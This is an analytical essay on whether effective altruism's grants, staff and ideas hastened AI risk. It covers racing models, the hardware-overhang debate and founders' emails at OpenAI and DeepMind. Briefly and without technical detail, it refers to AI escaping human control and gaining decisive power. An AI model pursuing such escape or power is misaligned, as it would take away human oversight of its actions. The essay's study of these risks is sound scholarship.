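# Whether Effective Altruism's AI Investments Accelerated the Risks They Targeted

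## The charge, the movement and the companies

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophical and social movement whose followers use evidence and careful reasoning to look for the most effective ways of helping others, then give money or choose careers accordingly. It began with charity for the world's poorest people. During the 2010s, many of its donors and members turned to the danger of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence. Some of the movement's money and many of its people went to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Critics inside the movement now argue that this involvement hastened the danger it was meant to reduce.

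### How a charity movement came to AI

The movement dates to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). According to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*, its staff and those of the careers adviser 80,000 Hours coined the name "effective altruism" in 2012, when they founded the Centre for Effective Altruism.

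Effective altruism's central method is to compare how much good different efforts do. *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's own website, gives the standard example: bednets against malaria save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save one life. Someone who takes such gaps seriously, and gives no extra weight to people who live nearby, will look for problems that are large, solvable and neglected. Few followers do this research themselves. The encyclopedia entry *Effective Altruism* describes how many base their donations very closely on the advice of a few "meta-charities", such as GiveWell, which assess other charities. A small number of advisers can therefore move a lot of money at once, and 80,000 Hours has a similar influence on careers. This helps explain why some people think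 a fairly small movement could have changed the course of an industry.

*Effective altruism in depth* lays out the case for worrying about AI. The leading companies want to build AI that equals or beats humans at every task. Various arguments and expert surveys suggest that someone will more likely than not succeed this century, and many forecasters expect it within a decade. Technological progress could then speed up dramatically. People might also lose control of systems far more capable than themselves, and would then have about as much say over their future as chimpanzees have over theirs. Many effective altruists are also longtermists, who see improving the long-term future as a key moral priority and think the loss of all future generations would be far worse than almost anything else. The problem is also neglected, with a few thousand researchers working on it compared with hundreds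 of thousands, or possibly millions, working on making AI more powerful.

The two groups of researchers in that comparison do what the field calls alignment research and capabilities research. Alignment research is meant to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while capabilities research makes them more capable. Much of the dispute is about work that does both. In 2017, for example, safety-minded researchers published a method now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. They wanted models to follow human preferences, which also makes models much easier to sell.

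The fear of advanced AI is older than effective altruism. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in 2009 he launched LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong and a few related blogs. Its members use probability theory and the psychology of bias to try to think more accurately, and many of them believe that AI could end humanity. The community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, though some people belong to one and reject the other. Yudkowsky's early circle did not always want AI development to go slowly. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, a hostile critic of both movements, points out in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* that a mailing list Yudkowsky created in 2001 included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity" among its topics.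 The Singularity is a hypothetical moment at which AI begins to redesign itself and quickly surpasses human intelligence.

### The funder and the companies

Open Philanthropy is the largest EA-aligned grantmaker. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It is now called Coefficient Giving, but nearly everything in dispute happened under the old name. It says it has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). That figure covers all its causes, including malaria vaccines and housing policy, so it doesn't show how much went to AI.

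DeepMind was the first of the three companies. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman set out explicitly to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can. According to Torres in Salon, Hassabis and Legg spoke in 2010 at the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Yudkowsky had co-founded with the investor Peter Thiel and the engineer Ray Kurzweil. Hassabis then asked Thiel for money and got $1.85 million. Google later bought DeepMind.

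Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI as a nonprofit. Its researchers built the GPT series of language models and improved them largely by scaling, which means training a model with more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, set off the present AI boom.

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left OpenAI after a dispute with its management and founded Anthropic, a rival that they said would put safety first. Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research and had helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to the moderator who introduced him at a Council on Foreign Relations event.

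| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind |
| 2011 | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to EA and rationalist causes, invests in DeepMind |
| 2015 | Altman, Musk and others start OpenAI; Open Philanthropy begins to fund AI safety |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy makes a grant to OpenAI |
| 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2; Microsoft invests $1 billion in the company |
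| 2020 | OpenAI opens GPT-3 to outside developers |
| 2021 | The Amodeis and five colleagues found Anthropic; Tallinn leads its first large funding round, of $124 million |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT; the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a large EA donor and an early investor in Anthropic, goes bankrupt |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its responsible scaling policy, a commitment to apply set safeguards before it builds or releases models above set capability levels |
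| November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who soon returns |
| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy renames itself Coefficient Giving |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic lists its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange |

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in that listing, the largest in history, and its share price briefly implied a value of more than $2 trillion on the first day, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Other outlets gave lower figures of $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026) and over $1.3 trillion (Tangermann, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, 2026). Tangermann also notes that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

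### What the critics allege

The charge is that effective altruists and rationalists helped found, fund and staff OpenAI and Anthropic, and that powerful AI is therefore arriving sooner, and in a more reckless race, than it otherwise would.

Effective altruists could have accelerated the risks of AI through money, people or ideas. A grant or an early investment can matter far more than its size suggests when few others will provide funding. Safety-minded engineers joined AI companies, often on the movement's advice, and some of them built the systems that made the companies well known. And after years of reading that AGI will be the most consequential invention in history, some ambitious people may decide to try to invent it.

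The critics allege two harms. One is acceleration, meaning that a given level of AI capability arrives earlier than it would have otherwise. As a made-up example, suppose that without the movement nobody would have built a model as good as GPT-3 until 2022. OpenAI had one in 2020, so the acceleration would be two years. The 2022 date is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened without the movement. Nobody can observe what would have happened, and most of the disagreement is about that.

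The other harm is racing, in which developers move faster or take less care because they fear a rival will get there first. Racing and acceleration often occur together, but either can happen without the other. A company with no competitors could bring a capability forward by years, while two rivals could cut their safety tests short to beat each other to a release and hardly change when any capability becomes possible. The scaling of GPT-3 seems to be mainly a question of acceleration. The founding of Anthropic gave OpenAI a serious new competitor, so it seems to be at least as much a question of racing.

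Inside the movement, the charge comes mainly from people who work on AI safety, or organise and train those who do, and who write on LessWrong and the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. They think the danger is real and judge their colleagues by whether they reduce it. The harshest critics hold that scaling GPT, and then starting a company to compete with it, each left so much less time to make AI safe that nothing the researchers responsible did afterwards could make up for it. Their opponents, often friends or former co-workers, answer that powerful AI was coming anyway and that careful people should be among those who build it.

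Most of the hostility toward effective altruism in 2026 had nothing to do with the charge that it accelerated AI. Nolan and Forlini describe repeated attacks by Trump administration officials on EA as a source of AI "doomerism", including a Department of War post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism". Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported an effort by the president's allies to make Dario Amodei the face of it. These critics make the opposite complaint, that effective altruists exaggerate the risk and hold back American AI. If the officials are right about the risk, acceleration did little harm and may even have done some good.

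Some outsiders do accuse EA of speeding up AI development. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, wrote that EA was driving AI research and creating a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. Torres, in Salon, goes further and finds it plausible that without the "doomers" there would be no AGI race at all. Torres supports this very large claim mostly by listing who spoke at whose conference and who invested in whose company. Those connections are real, but they don't show what Hassabis, Altman or Google would have done without them.

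### Who and what counts as effective altruist

EA has no membership list. *Effective altruism in depth* counts anyone who tries to apply EA's principles to find better ways to help others, however much they give and whichever cause they choose. By that standard, nearly every idealist in Silicon Valley belongs to the movement. The group is much smaller if it includes only people who call themselves effective altruists, because the label became a liability after FTX collapsed.

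Anthropic is the hardest case. Daniela Amodei has told journalists that she does not identify with the terminology, and compared the relationship to overlapping with a political ideology without belonging to the party. Yet Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and served as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. All seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded GiveWell, later led Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The journalist Alex Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, sorts the employees whom the listing made rich into "out-and-out effective altruists", those "hiding in plain sight" and the "EA-curious". His categories are a joke, but they describe the problem fairly. Some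 of the fiercest opposition to Anthropic also comes from effective altruists, so the movement never acted as one body.

OpenAI's relationship to the movement is unclear in a different way. Neither Altman nor Musk was a member, although Musk spoke at the movement's main conference in 2015 and Torres cites a magazine profile that says Altman once embraced EA. Fortune (2023) reported that at least two directors on the board that dismissed Altman, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, had ties to the movement, and that it was unclear whether a third, the co-founder Ilya Sutskever, belonged to it.

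Some rule is necessary, or each side can redraw the boundary to suit its argument. From here on, a person counts as EA-linked at a given time if by then they had

- publicly identified with effective altruism or the rationalist community, for which the Giving What We Can pledge is enough; or
- held a job, a board seat or a formal advisory post at an organisation that exists to pursue either movement's aims; or
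- become one of the main long-term donors to such organisations.

Money counts if an EA-linked person or organisation decided where it went. Ideas count if EA-linked people developed or spread them, regardless of who later acted on them.

Under this rule, Karnofsky, Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried count as part of the movement, as does Dario Amodei, whatever label Amodei prefers today. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Legg do not, and the movement's effect on them belongs under ideas. The billions that Microsoft, Amazon and Google later invested are also excluded. Thiel is a harder case because Thiel co-founded the Singularity Summit and gave money to rationalist institutions. Excluding Thiel's investment in DeepMind from the movement's money is the cautious choice, and it makes the charge somewhat weaker. The decision about Amodei matters much more, because without Amodei the argument about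 people loses a leader of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and the chief executive of Anthropic. A critic would then have to rely far more on grants, investments and essays.

Having ties to EA does not make a person or company guilty of anything. An engineer who would have joined OpenAI without ever hearing of effective altruism adds nothing to the movement's share of the acceleration, and neither does funding that another investor would have supplied a month later.

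### What each kind of evidence can show

The report starts with theory because developing AI earlier is not automatically worse. Models of technological races help determine when it is worse and how to divide responsibility among the many people who contributed, but they can't show which case the real world resembles. Founders' letters are good evidence of what the founders thought when they wrote them, or at least of what they wanted each other to believe. Recollections from years later are weaker evidence. Financial records establish the sums, dates and terms, but not who else would have paid.

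Research papers carry names and dates, so we can trace who built what and which rivals adopted it. Each estimate of the months or years lost depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise, though such estimates seem to answer the question most directly. The OpenAI board crisis helps with the narrower question of whether board seats gave safety-minded people any real power over a company. The companies' conduct since then bears on whether rivals copied Anthropic's safeguards or just hurried to match its products. The defence, which holds that these people made AI development safer than it would have been without them, has to rely on the same kinds of record.

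The people who took part have also given their own judgments. They know things that no outsider does, but many have a reputation to protect, and some have had large holdings of Anthropic shares since November 2026.

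## When building AI sooner raises the danger, and how to count a movement's share

The critics assume that building powerful AI sooner is bad, but some people at OpenAI in its early years thought it might be good. If they were right, effective altruists could have sped up AI by years without doing any harm.

### Why an earlier date might be worse

Building AI sooner can raise the danger by leaving less time to prepare. Suppose that companies build AI capable of escaping human control in 2040, and that researchers work out how to control it in 2042. For two years, nobody could handle the technology safely. If someone brings the AI forward to 2038 and the safety research stays on schedule, the dangerous period doubles to four years. Lawmakers also need time to understand a technology before they can regulate it well. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes both points, arguing that when speed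 matters most, developers have less room for caution and society has less time to adapt.

In this example, the gap between the two dates matters more than either date. Suppose a project brings the AI forward by one year, to 2039, and the safety methods forward by two, to 2040. It has accelerated AI but cut the dangerous period in half. This is the idea behind differential progress, the principle that people should speed up safety relative to capabilities. The principle doesn't rule out every acceleration, but it is hard to apply because nobody knows how much safety research is left to do, even though anyone can see what a new model can do. People can therefore use the principle to defend almost any capabilities project that has some value for safety.

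### How competition changes the risk

With several developers, each may also take fewer precautions in order to finish first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has some skill at building AI, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
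3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. That AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, so μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, and if μ is 10, dropping them rarely changes who wins.

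Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. That expected loss is ε/n. The teams keep trimming their precautions while the gain is bigger than the loss, and stop when the two are equal, at

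s = μ / (en)

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, so more rivals and more enmity both make a disaster likelier.

The answer changes when the teams know more. A team that knows only its own skill gambles if it is weak and takes more care if it is strong. When everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader only has to worry about the runner-up. If the leader is ahead by Δ, it can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e before the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. With μ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

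| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

These percentages aren't real-world estimates, but they suggest that starting a third AI company generally adds risk. However, when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, extra teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely beats a large field. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

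In every row, the teams are safest when they know nothing, but this is not enough to conclude that AI companies should keep secrets from each other. The EA Forum's entry *AI race* warns that a culture of secrecy might stop rivals from building trust, and lower trust probably means higher enmity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing tends to promote secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

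The leader's margin is probably the most useful part of the model for the charge against effective altruism. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5. If a newcomer closes the gap to 0.2, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. But the same formula also supports the case for putting a careful developer in front, because a bigger lead leaves more room for precautions. A new safety-minded company could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on whether it narrows or widens the lead.

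The model specifies the order in which teams finish but not the year, so we can use it to study racing but not acceleration. The teams also all have the same values. A more conscientious team that always insisted on complete safety would just lose more often.

In later models, the race runs over many rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer can follow safety procedures, which cost money and slow it down, or ignore them and go faster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same set-up, with a chance of disaster that rises each time the winner skips its precautions. In the version in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an unsafe move earns 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one, while a safe move earns 1.0 and 0.6. Players are tempted to be unsafe because it always earns more in the current round, but it raises the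 chance that the company suffers a setback later.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a game of this kind responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A simple game is very different from decision-making at a company, but if companies behave at all like these players, a new competitor does the most damage when it overtakes another company.

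### The case for building sooner

Computer chips become cheaper and more plentiful every year. If AI developers hold back, they create a hardware overhang, a buildup of unused computing power that could let whoever finally uses it leap ahead suddenly. The web took off in a similar way. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes its rapid spread to the computers and modems that people already had. If developers instead build AI early, while computing power is scarce, progress should come in smaller steps and give people time to adjust.

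Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021, discussed the argument in an August 2022 comment on Jacob Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. The argument had been fairly common at OpenAI in the early days, and Christiano thought in hindsight that the effect was real. He guessed that it outweighed all the extra direct work the AI safety community would have done if AI progress had been slower five years earlier. But he was not defending OpenAI's early acceleration, because when a reader asked, he said that its other downsides were "larger still", such as the safety community having less time to grow.

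Remmelt Ellen, who has worked with the research programme AI Safety Camp and is one of Anthropic's harshest critics, replies that using more chips causes manufacturers to make more. As OpenAI's needs grew, Microsoft built extra data centres and filled them with Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia expanded production. A developer who uses up spare chips may therefore help to increase the number available later.

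Whether Christiano or Ellen is right seems to depend on the year. Around 2017, Nvidia sold most of its chips for video games and other non-AI uses, and AI companies were too small to affect production much. The stock of chips was going to grow whatever OpenAI did, so Christiano's argument has some merit. Once AI companies became the main reason to build more chip factories, Ellen's argument was stronger. Yet Sam Altman was still using the overhang argument in February 2023. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* points out that this argument fits badly with his plans to expand the supply of chips. Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, gives overhang as one reason to oppose a pause in AI development. A pause would create an overhang if chip factories kept running, but governments could limit chip production too.

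Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the whole argument on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies their book about AI risk. According to their page *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, even a fully used stock of chips can suddenly become an overhang. An AI that needs a large part of the world's computing power might discover better algorithms, and the same chips could then run thousands of copies. Chips used for training also become free once training ends. Yudkowsky and Soares add that alignment takes "serial effort", in which each step depends on the one before, so more researchers can't simply make up for lost years.

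The LessWrong discussion of *Steelmanning OpenAI's short timelines slow takeoff goal* reduces the dispute to a single trade-off between the good an extra year of alignment research would do and the harm an extra year of overhang would cause. Research done too early might not be worth much. One participant noted that in 2013 nobody could have predicted that language models would become the most powerful AI systems.

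A separate argument for building sooner is that safety researchers need capable models to study. Christiano expects most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous. Commenters on Hilton's post replied that the worst problems may not show up in time, because a system can look fine until it is powerful enough to do serious harm.

Even if Christiano is right, researchers need a long period with models that are capable but not yet dangerous, and an early start doesn't guarantee one. If GPT-3 and the first dangerous AI both arrive two years earlier, the period between them stays the same length. It gets longer only if the dangerous AI arrives less than two years earlier. That could happen if early scaling uses up an overhang and slows later progress, so this argument partly depends on the previous one.

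The remaining argument, which Anthropic's leaders have emphasized, is that careful developers should be in front. Someone who believes this may prefer a careful company building powerful AI in 2024 to a careless one building it in 2026. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that developers who abandon safety may build it first anyway. Even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them could decide for everyone. People who favour racing often assume that it is the best choice whatever the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* disputes this, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. A careful company that speeds up to gain a lead may lose it by provoking its rivals to speed up too.

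### "Someone else would have done it"

Many defenders of the movement's record say that if its people hadn't built these systems, someone else would have. This is a good reason to lower the estimate of the harm, but rarely to zero, because even if a rival was only one month behind, the movement still made the systems arrive a month sooner.

The benefits shrink in the same way. If another laboratory would have developed RLHF a year later, its inventors deserve credit only for making it available a year sooner. When a critic told Christiano that his work on RLHF could have made no difference if others would have done it anyway, he answered that doing things sooner matters a lot and is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. He was defending his own research, but the same reasoning equally supports the critics of scaling. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalls people arguing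 that work on RLHF was valuable because it might well not happen without them. That argument makes it hard for them to claim afterwards that any harm from RLHF would have happened anyway.

The harm and the benefit don't have to shrink equally. A company might replace an engineer within weeks but never hire another one willing to object to an unsafe release. The engineer would then do little harm by joining, and perhaps a lot of good. Ellen argues for roughly the reverse, that customers and governments would have forced companies to add many of the same safety features anyway. Either could be true of a particular person or project, but anyone who relies on such a difference needs evidence for it.

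It is also easy to count the same acceleration twice. Suppose GPT-3 needed both EA-linked researchers and Microsoft's computers, and would have come two years later if either had been missing. The researchers and the computers each made a difference of two years, but the model didn't arrive four years early. In an argument about ChatGPT, Christiano similarly complained that if people credit every product launch and every decision at Google with a large effect, the effects soon add up to far more than there is to explain. An estimate of the movement's effect should therefore compare the actual world with one that lacks all of the movement's contributions, rather than add up separate estimates for grants, researchers and essays.

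### Counting the good along with the bad

That imaginary world would also lack whatever good the movement did. LessWrong users debated this in March 2026 while discussing capacity-building, which means funding to recruit and train people to work on a cause. Critics argued that if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic count as results of capacity-building, then it has probably done much more harm than good. A defender replied that anyone who counts so broadly must also credit capacity-building with the wider movement that worries about catastrophic risks. Without that movement, the defender thought, the world would face the same dangers more blindly and with less time to usefully prepare.

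This symmetry rule seems right, but it doesn't settle the argument. Another participant accepted it and still found it "pretty plausible" that capacity-building had done net harm. Critics can count narrowly, for example by looking only at one grant and its direct results, and leave out the general rise in concern about AI. But they can't count distant harms and only direct benefits, and defenders can't do the reverse. The benefits also have to pass the counterfactual test, since many people might have started to worry about AI anyway once they could talk to it.

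A simple formula puts these pieces together:

**net harm = (months of speed-up × harm per month) − safety gains**

One can measure harm in percentage points of added risk of catastrophe. The harm from each month lost to faster AI development isn't constant, because losing a month in 2018, when few people worked on AI safety, may matter much less than losing one just before AI becomes dangerous. If the overhang argument is correct for some period, the harm per month is smaller in that period and could even be negative. The simplest way to include the harm from racing is to subtract it from the safety gains, which can then fall below zero.

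If the movement sped up AI by six months, and each month of speed-up added 0.1 percentage points of risk, to use invented figures, it would have added 0.6 points. Its involvement would then have been worthwhile only if it reduced the risk by more than that in other ways. Real guesses for the speed-up alone range from a few days to several years, partly because people are guessing about different contributions.

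## What founders' letters and recollections show about the influence of ideas

The movement's ideas reached the AI companies before its money did. Someone who accepted Yudkowsky's claim that AI would become immensely powerful, and thought a careful team could manage the danger, had a good reason to start an AI company. Critics say DeepMind and OpenAI began this way.

### How DeepMind met its first investor

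Shane Legg contributed to Yudkowsky's 2001 mailing list and later commented on his LessWrong posts, according to Salon. Connections like these helped DeepMind in 2010. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation that drew on more than 80 interviews, reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel at a party in Thiel's San Francisco house. A fuller text of the article (ABS News Service, 2023) adds that one of Hassabis's two colleagues, presumably Legg, had met Yudkowsky years before and secured speaking slots for them at the Singularity Summit, which guaranteed them an invitation to the party. Hassabis had prepared for a year. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the tension between the bishop and the knight and didn't ask for money. Thiel invited the founders back the next day and soon agreed to invest £1.4 million.

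Yudkowsky's circle introduced Hassabis to the investor but probably didn't inspire his ambition, since he had spent a year preparing for the meeting, which suggests he had already decided what he wanted to build. Legg was more likely drawn in by the ideas, because he had spent years taking part in the discussions. In 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind, he wrote on LessWrong that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

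Mustafa Suleyman told the Times that he saw no contradiction in building what one fears, because the benefits were huge and "the goal is to mitigate the downsides". Such statements are common in interviews, but the terms the founders set when they sold the company partly support his. They insisted that nobody use their technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered more money than Google but refused the conditions, and they sold to Google. The ethics board met only once, in August 2015.

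The warnings also brought in investors. Yudkowsky's blog posts convinced Jaan Tallinn that AGI could be an existential risk, and Tallinn invested in DeepMind. His role was smaller than some critics suggest. He has pointed out that his fund joined only the second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

Elon Musk's investment in DeepMind is the clearest case of a warning that led to money for AI development. In about 2012, Musk told Demis Hassabis that he wanted to colonise Mars so that people could escape disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed them there. Musk hadn't thought of that, and according to Metz and colleagues he soon invested to be closer to the technology. But Hassabis was selling shares in the company when he gave the warning, and nobody knows whether he got the argument from Yudkowsky.

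### What Altman and Musk wrote to each other

By 2015, the best-known statement of the danger was the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argues that an AI much smarter than people could gain decisive power over the world, and that its makers might get only one chance to give it safe goals. Altman and Musk both read the book, and each met Bostrom at least once in 2015. Altman wrote on his blog that year that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In January 2015, Musk attended a conference in Puerto Rico where the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, brought together AI researchers and people who feared a catastrophe.

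Musk later sued OpenAI, and the case made many of the founders' emails public. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes exhibits that go back to 2015. On 25 May of that year, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that "the answer is almost definitely not". Since it was probably coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he ran, with a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

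Altman used "someone else would have done it" as a reason to act years before anyone used it as a defence. He raised the possibility of stopping AI and dismissed it in one sentence, without an argument.

In June, Altman proposed building "the first general AI" to give individuals more power, and wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He suggested that five people govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz's inclusion suggests a direct link to effective altruism, since he was already the movement's largest donor, but Altman may simply have wanted another rich technology founder like the others on the list. By November, the planned board was Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, with two outsiders to be added later.

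Musk has since said his main reason was that Google's co-founder Larry Page didn't take AI safety seriously. The Times reports that the two men quarrelled at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, where Page called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. If that date is right, the quarrel came two months after Altman's proposal and can't have prompted it. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013 and writes that Musk then urged Hassabis not to sell to Google because "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry" (summarised in Fortune, 2023). The earlier date fits Musk's story much better. Either way, Altman's letter shows that the plan for a new laboratory did not come from Musk alone.

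The emails also show how quickly worry about AI turned into worry about a competitor. In February 2016, Musk told his co-founder Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI had to hire the best people or lose. He thought DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, Musk would be a player with very high enmity.

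Brockman and Sutskever shared some of this fear. In 2017, they wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They agreed with him that Hassabis might create one, but objected that Musk's terms would let Musk do the same. In a timeline published during the lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) says Musk had demanded majority ownership and absolute control. OpenAI was defending itself, but the founders' email, written long before the lawsuit, supports the claim about control.

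At least one warning from the rationalist community reached OpenAI's founders directly, and they partly accepted it but continued their work. In January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, someone sent Musk an essay from Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, which argued that giving AI away to everyone could be dangerous. Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. Sutskever answered within the hour that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was useful in the meantime for recruitment, to which Musk replied "Yup".

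### How far to trust the letters

Altman was asking for help from a rich man who feared both AI and Google, so he had good reason to write about both. His co-founders had trouble judging his motives, and outsiders with a few dozen emails are unlikely to do better. In 2017, after nearly two years working together, Brockman and Sutskever asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They complained that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed.

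The fear was real in at least some cases. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to a 62-page record of a debate about AI strategy in October 2013 between Yudkowsky, Dario Amodei and others, when Amodei had no job in technology. Alexander uses it as evidence that AI companies did not invent the danger to promote their products. The record also supports the critics' case, because Amodei discussed the end of humanity with Yudkowsky before he went on to build advanced AI. Amodei and two other safety-minded researchers, Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, attended the 2015 dinner at the Rosewood hotel in California where Altman and Musk discussed starting a laboratory.

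The pay offers are also useful evidence because they had consequences. Brockman's emails list the founding team's salary as $275,000 a year plus some Y Combinator stock. Facebook had verbally offered one member of the team about $1.25 million. That researcher presumably cared about the mission, or at least about working with these colleagues. But OpenAI also recruited Sutskever from Google with a salary of $1.9 million, according to Fortune, so it didn't rely on idealism alone.

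### Altman's tweet and Yudkowsky's view

On 3 February 2023, Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces the text, in which Altman said Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman also joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

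Critics often quote Altman's remark about Yudkowsky, and it deserves some weight because Altman was there. But he was teasing Yudkowsky, who had been publicly blaming people like him for the coming end of the world, and it suited Altman to shift some of the blame back. The Times independently supports the claim about DeepMind, but the claim about OpenAI rests mostly on Altman's word, and his emails to Musk in May and June 2015 never mention Yudkowsky. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* repeats that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision", but it cites Altman, so it isn't independent evidence.

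Yudkowsky agrees that the warnings led to OpenAI, and thinks the result was a disaster. In 2021, he wrote that its launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". In a 2023 podcast interview, he described seeing Musk at a conference about AI risk, apparently the one in Puerto Rico, and hoping that powerful people were finally going to act. The outcome was OpenAI, which he called "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything". He thought the founders had worried about which elite would control AI when the real problem was that nobody knew how to control it. He described spreading the technology widely as putting "a demon summoning circle in every household".

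The emails mostly support Yudkowsky. They contain far more about Google, DeepMind and salaries than about how to make an AI safe. He is less fair in ignoring the precautions the founders did discuss, such as Altman's proposal in November 2015 that the board approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. He also said that Musk chose openness so that his friends would stop calling him a Luddite, but this is a guess about Musk's motives.

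If Yudkowsky is right about the rest, the people who acted on his side's message missed its most important part, the warning that nobody knows how to control AI. That warning is a reason to stop, but an ambitious person can easily hear it as a challenge. The claim that AI could be the most powerful technology ever is easy to remember and exciting to a founder.

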